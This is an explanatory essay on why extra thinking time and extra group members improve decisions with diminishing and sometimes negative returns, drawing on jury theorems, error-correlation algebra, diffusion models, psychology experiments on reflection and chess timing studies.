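# Diminishing returns to thinking longer and to adding more minds

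## Why extra time and extra people can help, and why the gains shrink

Someone trying to get a difficult decision right can think about it for longer or involve more people. Courts, hospitals and central banks do both. Research on how much either helps goes back at least to 1785, when the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes, and now spans statistics, psychology, political science, biology and computer science. Researchers have broadly found that the first additions of time or people often help a lot and later ones help less. Under some conditions, adding still more of either makes the decision worse.

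Extra time and extra people can improve a decision up to a point and then stop helping. Three doctors may well be more accurate than one even if thirty are no more accurate than three, and ten minutes on a puzzle may beat one minute even if an hour is no better than ten. Most people assume that extra thought and extra people reliably improve decisions, which, taken literally, would mean that accuracy rises with every addition, on every sort of task. Testing this assumption means measuring the marginal return, which is the gain in accuracy from one more unit of time or one more participant, and checking whether it stays above zero.

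Members of a group can judge separately and combine their judgments with a rule such as an average or a vote, which is called aggregation. Or they can deliberate, weighing the reasons together before they decide. A person thinking alone also deliberates. Most of the theory starts from aggregation, which has much simpler mathematics because nobody changes anybody else's mind.

### Noise and shared error

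When several people estimate the same quantity, part of each person's error is noise, which differs from one judgement to the next. One person misreads a figure, and another happens to think of a high number first. Some of these errors are too high and others too low, so they tend to cancel when the estimates are averaged. This is how the crowd in Francis Galton's report came so close to the weight of an ox. The rest is shared error, which all the estimates have in common, so averaging doesn't remove it. If everyone has read the same wrong number in a newspaper, the average is that wrong number, however many people contribute. A single mind's attempts at a problem can also share an error, if they all start from the same mistake.

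A little algebra shows how much each part matters. Write a judge's error on a question as b + c + e. Here b is a constant lean that all the judges have on every question, c is an error that all of them make on this particular question but that changes from question to question, and e is the judge's own noise. Let σ² be the variance of c + e (its average squared size), and let ρ (rho) be the share of that variance that comes from c. Then ρ is also the correlation between any two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Averaging n judges leaves b and c exactly as they were and divides the variance of e by n, so the expected squared error of the average is

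b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Only the last term shrinks as the group grows. Take judges with no constant lean (b = 0), a typical individual miss of 10 units (σ = 10) and a fairly modest correlation of ρ = 0.3:

| Judges | Expected squared error | Typical miss | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 44 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 37 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
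| No limit | 30 | 5.5 | 3.3 |

The second judge reduces the squared error by 35 points, the third by about 12, the tenth by less than one, and the hundredth by less than a hundredth of a point. If the judges' errors were fully independent, a hundred judges would bring the squared error down to 1. A constant bias of 5 units shared by all the judges would add 25 to every row, and adding more judges would not remove it.

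The last column comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which calculates how many fully independent judges would be as accurate as n judges whose errors have correlation ρ. This effective number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which cannot exceed 1/ρ. Even the whole population of a country would be only about as accurate as 3.3 independent judges at ρ = 0.3, or two at ρ = 0.5.

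ρ is hard to estimate in practice. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, collects measured correlations between experts' judgements, but ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two good forecasters agree partly because both are tracking the truth, so the published figures overstate ρ. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, who forecast its yearly page sales from the same five pieces of information, had an average correlation of 0.60. The figures were 0.76 to 0.79 for medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 for economic modelling, and 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasting. If ρ were 0.60, the formula would cap any panel at 1.7 effective judges.

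An older formula by the psychologist Robin Hogarth, which Broomell and Budescu also give, uses the correlations between judgements. If each judge's forecasts correlate r with the outcome and q with each other's, the average of n judges correlates √n·r/√(1 + (n − 1)q) with the outcome. The gains still shrink as judges are added. With r = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the correlation with the outcome is 0.50 for one judge, 0.61 for five, and below 0.65 for any number.

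Broomell and Budescu point to common training and common data as reasons experts err together, and in their model the biggest driver is correlation among the cues experts use. If five facts all tend to point the same way, it hardly matters how each expert weighs them. This suggests choosing new judges who differ from the old ones. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues proved that the best judge to add is the one whose estimates differ most from the rest, and that judges whose estimates correlate negatively are better than independent ones.

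They also showed that averaging is hard to beat even when everyone is biased. In data from a sports betting experiment that deliberately pushed people towards biased predictions, the crowd was not especially accurate but still did better than its individual members. The exception is a task on which the group can pick out its best member with certainty. It can do this when the answer is checkable, meaning that people can recognise it as right once someone proposes it, as they can with some proofs.

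The formula works only if errors are not too extreme. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed expert forecasts of quantities whose true values later became known, and found that the percentage errors had very fat tails, meaning that a few estimates were wrong by enormous factors. Averages of such numbers converge slowly or not at all as more are added. In those data, the stated uncertainty of larger panels matched the outcomes better, but their average percentage error was higher. Using the median would reduce the influence of extreme estimates but would not correct errors that the experts share.

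### Votes

Many decisions, such as whether to convict a defendant or make an investment, are choices between two options, so there are no estimates to average. The classic result for such choices is Condorcet's jury theorem. It assumes that one option is correct, that the group decides by simple majority, that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

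If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among 3 voters is right about 65% of the time, among 11 about 75%, and among 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. It is right about 35% of the time with 3 voters, 25% with 11, and 2% with 101.

Both results come from the same mechanism. When two voters join a group with an odd number of members, they can change the verdict only if the existing majority is a single vote and both newcomers vote against it. If each voter is right with probability p, the newcomers correct wrong verdicts and overturn right ones in the ratio p to 1 − p. That ratio is 3 to 2 for voters who are right 60% of the time and 2 to 3 for voters who are right 40% of the time. One-vote majorities become rarer as the group grows, so the marginal return shrinks.

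The assumption that voters are independent fails in real life, even when they never speak to each other. As Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another but doesn't remove causes that affect all the voters at once, such as a shared witness, a shared textbook, or even a hot room. For example, a convincing liar who misleads one juror has probably misled the others too.

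One repair is to assume that votes are independent given the circumstances the voters share. If a witness lied, for example, one juror's chance of seeing through the lie may well not depend on whether the others do. This is plausible, but some circumstances are misleading, and in those the typical voter is right less than half the time. That violates Condorcet's other assumption, that voters are right more often than not. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

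In their revised theorem, as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way, so the evidence limits even a huge jury. Each added voter still improves the group's accuracy, but only if voters' competence is above one half by any given margin, such as ten percentage points, at least as often as it is below one half by the same margin.

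### When a moderate committee beats a large one

That condition is easy to break. Suppose a committee answers a series of yes-or-no questions. Three quarters of them are easy, and each member gets those right 70% of the time. The other quarter are misleading, and each member gets those right only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. Nobody can tell beforehand which kind a question is.

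| Members | Right on easy questions | Right on misleading questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 70.7% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 75.3% |
| 27 | 99% | 14% | 77.5% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 2% | 75.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 75% |

Accuracy peaks near 78% at 27 members and then declines towards 75%. Beyond 27 members, adding people barely improves accuracy on the easy questions but still reduces it on the misleading ones, where each member has a 40% chance of being right. Close splits remain common at larger committee sizes on these questions than on the easy ones, and each new pair of members is more likely to turn a right verdict wrong than a wrong one right. A small committee is less likely to reflect the views of experts as a whole, which helps on questions that most experts get wrong.

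Mirta Galesic, Daniel Barkoczi and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos made this argument in a 2018 paper, *Smaller crowds outperform larger crowds and individuals in realistic task conditions*, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?*. They used Condorcet's theorem to show when moderately sized groups perform best. This happens when the average member beats chance across all the questions, and when members' accuracy is further above one half on easy questions than below it on difficult ones.

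*Social learning strategies* (Galesic, 2017), a lecture on the work, gave figures for real questions in four fields. Experts were right on 88% of easy questions and 34% of difficult ones when forecasting elections, 81% and 41% in medicine, 86% and 43% in economics, and 86% and 38% in general knowledge. All four fields meet the conditions. If we assume, for illustration, that three quarters of the questions in each field are easy, the best committee has 5 members for elections, 7 for economics and general knowledge, and 11 for medicine. These committees are smaller than 27 because the experts are so good on the easy questions that a handful of them is nearly always right on those. Galesic's own advice was that five to nine members can do as well as a larger team or better.

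In the election example, an unlimited crowd is barely more accurate than one forecaster picked at random. On the same three-quarters assumption, the single forecaster is right 74.5% of the time, a committee of five 79%, and the crowd 75%.

However, making a committee too small does more harm than making it too large. An oversized committee loses only a few percentage points in all these examples, while going from one member to 11 gains almost 13 in the first. The questions were also classed as easy or difficult after the fact, by whether most experts turned out to be wrong. With few experts per question, some of those majorities will have been wrong through bad luck, so the difficult questions look more misleading than they are. Galesic also told the Santa Fe Institute, where she works, that the result is no argument against referendums and national elections, since many political choices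 have no right answer.

The biologists Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, found a similar peak in a different way. They considered animal groups, such as a shoal of fish choosing between two feeding places. Each member can follow either a private cue or a shared one. Members perceive the private cue separately, so their errors on it are independent. The shared cue, such as a landmark, looks the same to everyone, so all who follow it are right or wrong together. Each member uses the private cue with probability p and the shared cue otherwise, and the majority decides.

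Kao and Couzin proved that a very large group is certain to choose well only if more than half its members follow the private cue and get the right answer from it. This requires p to be greater than 1/(2r), where p is the share of members who follow the private cue and r is its reliability. Otherwise the shared cue decides the group's choice, even if only a minority follows it.

Suppose the private cue is right 60% of the time and 80% of the group uses it. In a large group, 48% of members then vote correctly on private information and 32% vote incorrectly, so the remaining 20%, who follow the shared cue, always decide the outcome. If the shared cue is right half the time, so is the large group, although each member alone is right 58% of the time. A group of about 33 would be right 70% of the time, because in a small group chance often produces enough correct private votes for a correct majority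 even when the shared cue is wrong. Accuracy declines slowly as the group grows beyond that, to 67% with 101 members and 55% with about a thousand.

When Kao and Couzin varied the cue reliabilities and the members' habits across all possible values, larger groups were always better in only 31% of cases. If members always used the more reliable cue, the share rose to 50%. If the private cue could also become less reliable for everyone at once, as a scent does in turbulent water, it fell to under 8%. These are percentages of the combinations of settings in a model, all weighted equally. Nobody knows how often each combination occurs in nature or human affairs, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how often small groups win in the world. The danger of a minority source that all its users read in the same way does carry over. Kao and Couzin mention news networks and influential individuals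 as examples.

### One mind with more time

One person can get some of the benefit of a panel by answering a question in several ways and averaging the results. In *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, Winkler and Clemen (2004) averaged assessments from several experts and also assessments that one expert had made using different methods. Both kinds of averaging improved accuracy, with diminishing returns.

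For time itself, the standard account comes from Ratcliff (1978), a psychologist who was studying how people retrieve memories. In this model, usually known as the diffusion model, a mind facing a two-way choice takes in a stream of unreliable evidence and keeps a running total. Evidence for one answer pushes the total up and evidence for the other pushes it down. Let v be the average pull towards the right answer and s the size of the momentary noise. Problems differ, so let η (eta) be the spread of the pull from one problem to the next. Now stop the clock at time t and make the person answer according to which side of zero the total is on. The probability of a right answer is

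Φ(vt/√(s²t + η²t²)),

where Φ is the normal cumulative probability, the area under the bell curve up to a given point. The evidence for the right answer grows in proportion to t. Momentary noise grows only as the square root of t, so time helps. But the variation between problems grows as fast as the evidence does.

With v = 1, s = 2 and η = 1, accuracy is about 67% at t = 1, 76% at t = 4 and 81% at t = 16. The first fourfold increase in time adds 9 percentage points and the second adds 5. Unlimited further time would add 3 more, since the ceiling is 84%.

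Dividing the expression through by t gives Φ(v/√(η² + s²/t)), which closely resembles the averaging formula. The noise term s²/t shrinks with time just as (1 − ρ)σ²/n shrinks with more judges, while η² stays constant like the shared error. On the 16% of problems beyond the ceiling, the pull is towards the wrong answer. The person has misread the question or learned something false, so further thought adds evidence for the wrong answer. If the pull is −0.5, the chance of a right answer falls from 40% at t = 1 to 16% at t = 16.

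Accuracy over all problems still rises with time in this version, because the bell-shaped spread of pulls makes a strong pull to the right answer more common than an equally strong pull to the wrong one. With a different mix of problems, thinking for too long can lower accuracy. If three quarters of problems have a pull of +1 and a quarter have a pull of −0.5, with the same momentary noise, accuracy climbs from 62% at t = 1 to about 77% near t = 20, then falls towards 75%. This is the same pattern as in the committee example, with moments in place of members.

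Extra time can also stop helping because the evidence runs out. In a common laboratory task, people watch a cloud of moving dots and say which way it is drifting. According to *Vision for the blind*, accuracy improves with viewing time up to about 400 to 450 milliseconds, and the quality of the evidence the eye delivers stops improving at about the same point. We can't infer from this how long a judge should study a contract, but one would expect the same quick rise and then plateau wherever a person has a fixed stock of information to work through.

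### Chosen time and imposed time

The formula above applies to imposed time, which a clock or an experimenter sets. Most thinking time is chosen time, meaning that people stop when they feel ready. Confusing the two can make extra time look harmful, because slow answers are often worse than fast ones even when more time would improve every answer.

In the model, a person can choose how long to think by answering as soon as the running total reaches a threshold on either side. Suppose half the problems have a strong pull (v = 2) and half a weak one (v = 0.25), with s = 2 as before and a threshold of 4. On the strong-pull problems, the person takes 1.9 units of time on average and is right 98% of the time. On the weak-pull problems, they take 3.9 units on average and are right 62% of the time. Plotting accuracy against time would make longer thinking look harmful, but the slower answers are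 less accurate because the pull on those problems is weaker.

Yet if the same person becomes more careful and raises the threshold to 6, accuracy rises to almost 100% on easy problems and 68% on hard ones. The slow answers were less accurate because hard problems take longer. If every problem had the same pull, slow and fast answers in this model would be equally accurate.

Experiments show that people are more accurate when given more time, but also that slower answers can be less accurate, sometimes in the same people. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, twenty-one people judged moving dots, either at their own pace or under a deadline of 1.4 seconds with a heavy penalty for missing it. The deadline cut the median response time from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds and accuracy from 86.8% to 77.8%. This is good evidence about the effect of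 time on accuracy because the experimenters controlled who was in a hurry and when. *Decisions are expedited through multiple neural adjustments spanning the sensorimotor hierarchy* reports an experiment on visual contrast in which pressure to be fast also lowered accuracy. Within each condition, however, accuracy fell steadily as response times rose beyond about 600 milliseconds.

Differences in difficulty may explain that decline, but people may also lower their threshold as the seconds pass and settle for weaker evidence. The paper on the contrast experiment favours an explanation of this kind, based on growing urgency. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* shows in simulations that both explanations can hold at once. Variation in the pull from trial to trial alone made slow answers less accurate, and a falling threshold made the decline steeper. Under either explanation,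 the lower accuracy of slow answers isn't evidence that the extra time did harm.

Very tight deadlines can reverse the pattern. In *Readout and delayed transmission of initial afferent V1 activity*, people were right 53% of the time when they had 400 milliseconds to make a hard contrast judgement, little better than guessing, and 57.6% of the time when they had 600 milliseconds. Their wrong answers were slightly faster than their right ones.

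So a record of how long people took and how well they did can't alone show what more time would have achieved. Chess data have this problem, since players spend longest on the hardest positions. Comparing slow people with fast people is no more reliable, because people differ in how much evidence they want before deciding. Evans, Bennett and Brown (2018), in *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, asked eighty students to earn as many points per minute as they could by judging moving dots, with a delay of about two seconds after each mistake. The students had to balance speed against accuracy. After some practice the average student was close to the best balance, but 24 were clearly too cautious and another 24 clearly too hasty, even though they all had the same task and instructions.

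## Experiments that told people to think harder

To find out what extra thinking does, psychologists have randomly told some people to reflect and others to answer at once. In most of these experiments, people told to hurry did worse than people told to reflect or people left to work at their own pace. Reflective people could outscore hurried ones simply because hurrying does harm, so that result alone isn't a reason to slow down, though management writers often cite it as one. To learn whether someone working at a normal pace should slow down, you have to compare that pace with slower thinking.

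Lawson, Larrick and Soll published that comparison in 2020. They knew of no earlier one for decision problems, although instructions to "think logically" had helped people with logic puzzles. They recruited 1,706 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each person 12 statistical problems, two for each of six well-known errors. One error is ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is in a particular case. Another is judging whether two things go together by counting only the cases where both occur.

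The control group gave their best answers and took as long as they liked. The slow group had to reflect deeply on each problem before answering, and the fast group had to give the first answer that came to mind. A fourth group could earn a 50-cent bonus if a randomly picked answer was right, and a fifth answered every problem twice, first quickly and then after reflection.

| Instruction | Right answers |
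|---|---|
| Give the first answer that comes to mind | 52.2% |
| Give your best answer (control) | 58.9% |
| Reflect deeply before answering | 61.6% |
| Earn a bonus for a right answer | about 60.5% |
| Answer twice: first answer | 50.7% |
| Answer twice: final answer | 59.1% |

Hurrying lowered scores by 6.7 percentage points. People told to reflect took about 20% longer than the control group and scored 2.7 points higher, but even that small gain is doubtful. It was statistically significant in only one of five analyses, and not after the researchers adjusted for the slow group happening to know slightly more statistics. The bonus had a similarly small effect. Extra time therefore clearly helped people who were working faster than their normal pace, but did little for people already at it.

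Hurrying still did more harm than slowing down did good when Lawson and colleagues excluded people who seemed not to have followed the instruction. Spending 20% more time may be too small a change to help much, but much stronger encouragement hasn't worked much better. Enke and colleagues offered people in Nairobi about a month's salary for right answers to problems of this kind. Participants spent about 40% longer, but their accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks.

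However, people probably think more slowly in an experiment full of difficult puzzles than they do in everyday life. Lawson and colleagues mention evidence that prompting people to slow down helps them spot fake news on social media, where they tend to make snap judgements. Results from statistical puzzles also may not predict what happens when experimenters tell doctors to slow down.

### Knowing the rule

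Lawson and colleagues argue that slowing down can help only people who already know the rule that solves the problem. Their main example is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people choose the second description because it sounds more like her. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more likely than the first.

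People who know that two things together can't be more probable than either alone may, given time, notice that the rule applies and correct their first impression. People who don't know the rule can only compare Linda with the stereotypes more carefully, which leads them to the same wrong answer with more confidence. In the diffusion model, the pull for them is towards the wrong answer.

To find out who knew which rule, the researchers asked two simpler questions about each of the six rules at least a day before the main problems. One question was whether Sally's car is more likely to have Bluetooth speakers, to be green, or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers. Nothing about Sally suggests a wrong answer, so people who know the rule should get this right. In the control group, people who got neither question right for a given rule solved 26.5% of the matching problems, and people who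 got both right solved 68.5%.

That 42-point difference is far larger than the 2.7 points from reflection, but the two figures aren't comparable because nobody in the experiment was taught anything. People who know one rule tend to know others and to reason better in general, and even scores on an unrelated rule were associated with a 30.7-point difference in performance. When the researchers estimated the two effects together, each right answer about the relevant rule was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of solving the problem, compared with 1.2 times for an unrelated rule. Knowing the relevant rule therefore seems to matter, but teaching it would probably improve performance by much less than 42 points. Lawson and colleagues cite other experiments in which brief training helped people avoid biases.

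Their own direct test didn't support the argument about slowing down. If the argument were right, the instruction to reflect should have helped people who had the rule more than people who didn't, but there was no sign that it did. The instruction had such a small effect overall, though, that this difference would have been hard to detect. Two other results fit the argument better. Hurrying seemed to do more harm to people who had the rule, although this fell just short of significance. In Nairobi, large payments helped only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where scores rose from about 35% to 48%. The test consists of short trick questions that need only simple arithmetic, and most people already have the rule for them.

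A person without the rule can also get it from somebody else, which is one reason groups do well on logic problems.

### Right at the first attempt

The best-known question on that test is about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together. The bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. In the traditional account, people who get it right also think of 10 cents first, then correct themselves by deliberating.

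Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, tested that account by asking people to answer each reasoning problem twice. People had to give the first answer immediately, and the researchers made deliberation difficult with short deadlines and a second task. In experiments of this kind, people typically have a few seconds to answer while they hold a complicated visual pattern in memory. Then they see the problem again and can take as long as they like. Many of the people who were right the second time had already been right the first time. If right answers came from correcting a bad intuition, most of them should have appeared only at the second attempt.

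How many depends on the problem. When 908 people took the Cognitive Reflection Test in this way, more than half of the right final answers had already been right at the first response. In Lawson and colleagues' experiment, the group that answered twice was right 50.7% of the time at first and 59.1% at the end, so up to 86% of the right final answers could have been right already. The true share is lower if some people abandoned a right answer. But in a pilot with the bat-and-ball question alone, only 8 of 88 people were right at first and 28 at the end, so at least 20 of those 28 needed the second attempt. (Lawson and colleagues asked for a quick first answer but set no deadline or memory task.)

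Some of the early right answers must be lucky guesses, particularly on problems with only two or three options. Even so, these experiments help explain why instructions to reflect achieve so little. Many people who can solve the problem do so within seconds, and many of the rest don't know the rule. Extra time can help only people who know the rule but need a while to see that it applies. Such people seem to be common on the bat-and-ball question and less common on the problems Lawson and colleagues used.

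The two-answer group's final answers were about as accurate as the control group's single answers (59.1% against 58.9%). Reflection only made up for the accuracy lost by rushing the first answer.

### Can reflection make choices worse?

Some psychologists have gone further and claimed that thinking harder makes certain choices worse. The most famous evidence comes from *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), in which 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about their reasons for choosing a university subject. The ratings of students who hadn't analysed the jams correlated at 0.55 with those of trained experts, compared with only 0.11 for students who had. In a second study, with 243 students choosing courses, those who analysed their reasons also agreed less with expert opinion.

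The usual explanation is that people can't easily say why they like a jam, so they give too much weight to reasons that are easy to put into words, such as chunkiness. However, both groups of jam tasters spent time writing reasons, so the experiment varied what they thought about and doesn't show the effect of thinking longer. It also used the experts' taste as the right answer, which is odd for a question about what a student likes.

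The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, raises the further problem that most of the students tasted all five jams before giving reasons for any of them, so they may have mixed them up. Five students in an early version gave their reasons straight after each jam, and they agreed better with the experts. Five people are far too few to settle whether the others mixed up the jams, but it is a real possibility.

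The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis argued that people facing a complicated choice should take in the information and then do something else, because conscious thought can handle only a few facts at once while unconscious thought can weigh many. In a 2006 experiment that he and his colleagues published in *Science*, people read about four imaginary cars, one feature at a time. Some then thought about the cars for a few minutes while others solved anagrams. Of those who solved anagrams, 60% picked the car with the most good features, compared with 25% of those who thought about the cars, which is no better than random guessing. The effect became known as deliberation without attention, and newspapers and broadcasters advised people to sleep on big decisions.

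There were only 20 people in each group, so the difference amounted to about seven people. Other researchers soon had trouble repeating the result. Acker's *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* tested 98 Australian students in 2008 and found no clear advantage for distraction, and little evidence of one when it combined 17 experiments. Newell and his colleagues ran eight experiments with between 40 and 64 people each, and none produced a statistically significant difference in either direction. In one study, they asked people how much each feature mattered to them. Most people chose the option that best fitted their own priorities, whether they had deliberated, been distracted or answered at once.

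Experiments this small could miss a real effect, and supporters of the theory replied that the effect appears only under the right conditions. In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) therefore ran a much larger test under the conditions the supporters had identified as best. Each of 399 students chose between cars and between apartments, making one choice after thinking and the other after three minutes of a word-search puzzle. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after thinking and 61.9% after the puzzle, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the choice each student made first, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%.

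Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 published comparisons, including their own. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, four significantly favoured deliberation, and 45 showed no significant difference. The average slightly favoured distraction, but the significant results in its favour came from small, imprecise experiments. This suggests that small experiments with the opposite result had gone unpublished. After a statistical correction for the missing results, the average advantage was almost exactly zero. Such corrections rely on guesses about unseen studies, so the large replication is stronger evidence.

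That replication also tested the effect of making people think for a set time. Half the students had to think for exactly three minutes, while the others could stop when they liked and took 23 seconds on average. The first group picked the best option 59.4% of the time and the second 56.9%. With about 200 students in each group, the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 7 points against the longer time to 12 points in its favour. But thinking for nearly eight times as long made no dramatic difference. This also counts against an earlier suggestion by Payne and colleagues that Dijksterhuis's deliberators did badly because they had to think for too long.

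Nieuwenstein and colleagues think people had made up their minds while they were still reading about the options. People couldn't look at the features again afterwards, so thinking longer meant going over what they remembered, probably to find support for the option they already preferred. As with the moving dots, extra time stops helping when there is no new evidence to take in. We can't infer from these experiments how long a buyer should take when they can look up more facts or compare the options in a table.

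The claim that distraction beats thought has not held up, but there is still some evidence that analysing a preference can disturb it. In an experiment described in Kellogg Insight's *The Downside of Deliberating* (2010), Loran Nordgren and Dijksterhuis asked 73 people to rate eight paintings twice. Half the paintings came from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and half from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston. People who deliberated told the two kinds apart as well as the others did, but their ratings changed more between the first time and the second. In another experiment, 90 people rated apartments, and those who deliberated were less consistent when each apartment had nine features, but not when it had three. Deliberation may therefore add noise to people's preferences without making their judgements worse on average. These samples are also small, so the finding needs a large replication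 too.

### Spending too long on close calls

Thinking can also be wasteful without making any single decision worse. Oud and colleagues (2016), in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, found that people with several choices to make in limited time spend too long on those where the options are nearly equal in value, so that it hardly matters which one they pick, and too little on those where the better option is worth much more. When the experimenters cut participants off for taking too long over a decision, the participants used their time better and earned more.

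The diffusion model shows how large the waste can be. Suppose the options differ in value by $2 in one choice and by 25 cents in another. The pull towards the better option is 2 in the first choice and 0.25 in the second, and the momentary noise is the same as before (s = 2). Someone who spends 2 units of time on the $2 choice and 4 on the 25-cent choice will pick the better option about 92% of the time in the first and 60% in the second. Swapping the two amounts of time changes these figures to about 98% and 57%. On average, the swap gains 11 cents on the $2 choice and loses less than one cent on the 25-cent choice.

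People spend the most time on close choices because they tend to think until they are fairly sure. That makes sense when the stakes are equal, as in a diagnosis where either mistake would be serious, but much less when the options are hard to tell apart because they are almost equally good. The cut-off helped by freeing time for other decisions, so the experiment doesn't show that thinking less improves a decision people face on its own.

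### The reputation of slow thinkers

People admire slow thinking more than its effect on accuracy justifies. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning*, De Neys and Raoelison (2025) ran 13 studies in which raters read short descriptions of people solving complex problems, either by following their intuition with little time or effort or by reflecting deeply. The descriptions gave each person's past accuracy as high or low, or left it out. Raters then judged how smart each person was, how good at reasoning, and whether they would follow that person's advice.

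*Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* (Dolan, 2025) reports that raters preferred the slow thinker even when both people had scored exactly 95%. The preference also held with raters in France and India. When raters could win a pound by betting on someone to solve a problem, they were far more likely to bet on a slow thinker. The preference was stronger when the descriptions left accuracy out, which is reasonable if people assume that careful thinkers are usually right. It's harder to justify when the two records are identical, although a rater might expect someone who reflects to cope better with an unfamiliar problem or to explain the answer better.

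The raters didn't need to reflect to reach this view. In one study, they still favoured the slow thinker when they had only six seconds to read a description and give a rating, about half the time people took without a limit. They also did so while memorising a pattern of crosses on a grid, much as in the two-response experiments. A follow-up, *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers* (Raoelison and De Neys, 2026), found the same preference among people who rely on intuition themselves.

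De Neys and Raoelison gave the descriptions 240 times to each of two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, and got nearly the same pattern of ratings. Both models are now old. They learned from text written by people, so their agreement is not independent evidence that slow thinkers reason better. De Neys told Dolan that the studies measured beliefs about good thinking, not how accurate either kind of thinking is. He also said that people may prefer intuition for personal decisions, such as choosing a partner.

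## Chess: what more thinking time buys a player and a program

Chess is well suited to measuring what slow thinking achieves, because we can record how long each move took and reliably measure how good it was. Each player in a tournament has a clock that runs during their own turns, and anyone who runs out of time loses. Chess programs, known as engines, now play far better than any human. An engine can score a move by how much worse it leaves the player than the best move would have, usually measured in pawns. A lead of one pawn is a considerable advantage between strong players. People also play chess at several speeds, so we can compare the same players with very different amounts of time.

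Players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%. Beginners are below 1,000 and grandmasters, who hold the highest title, are mostly above 2,500.

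### Professionals' slower moves are worse

In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) analysed more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 face-to-face games between professionals rated 2,500 or higher. The games were classical, with at least two hours per player; rapid, typically with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move; or blitz, typically with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. The researchers left out each player's first 15 moves, because professionals often play those from memory. They counted a move as right if it matched the first choice of the engine Stockfish 17, set to search 22 moves ahead.

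They measured a position's difficulty mainly by how many positions Stockfish had to examine to search that far and by how much better the best move was than the second best. They also adjusted for the time left on the clock, the stage of the game and who was winning. They compared each player's moves only with that player's other moves in the same game.

In positions of equal measured difficulty, players were less likely to find the best move when they took longer. Each extra minute was associated with a drop of 1.8 percentage points in classical games and 10.8 points in rapid games. In blitz, each extra ten seconds was associated with a drop of about 9 points. When the researchers sorted the moves in each time control into ten equal groups from fastest to slowest, the chance of finding the best move fell steadily from one group to the next, so very fast, obvious moves don't explain the pattern.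 The pattern also held in middlegames and endgames and for players who were winning or losing, and it didn't vary systematically with a player's strength.

This doesn't show that thinking longer made the moves worse, because the players chose how long to think. Stockfish's workload measures how hard a position is for a computer, but a position that is simple for a computer can confuse a person. Sunde and colleagues therefore also used Maia, an engine trained to predict human moves without searching ahead. Players did better when the move Maia predicted was nearly as good as the best one, which suggests that Maia's predictions reflect some of the difficulty people experience. Slower moves were still worse after this adjustment. However, engine-based measures of difficulty can't account for whether a player had recently studied a similar position.

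Sunde and colleagues explain their result with a version of the evidence-gathering model, in which players move quickly and well when the best move is clear to them, and slowly and less well when it isn't. Their other results fit this account. Among moves that took equally long, players did better when they had more time left. In classical games, players with ten more minutes on the clock were 0.8 percentage points more likely to find the best move. But a player with plenty of time left has often had an easier game, so this isn't clean evidence for the value of time either.

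### When the clock sets the pace

Comparing the same players at different speeds comes much closer to testing the effect of time. In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared rapid games that top grandmasters had played at six tournaments in Monaco, at less than 30 seconds per move, with classical games between the same players, at about three minutes per move. They used an engine to find blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one. Players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid ones.

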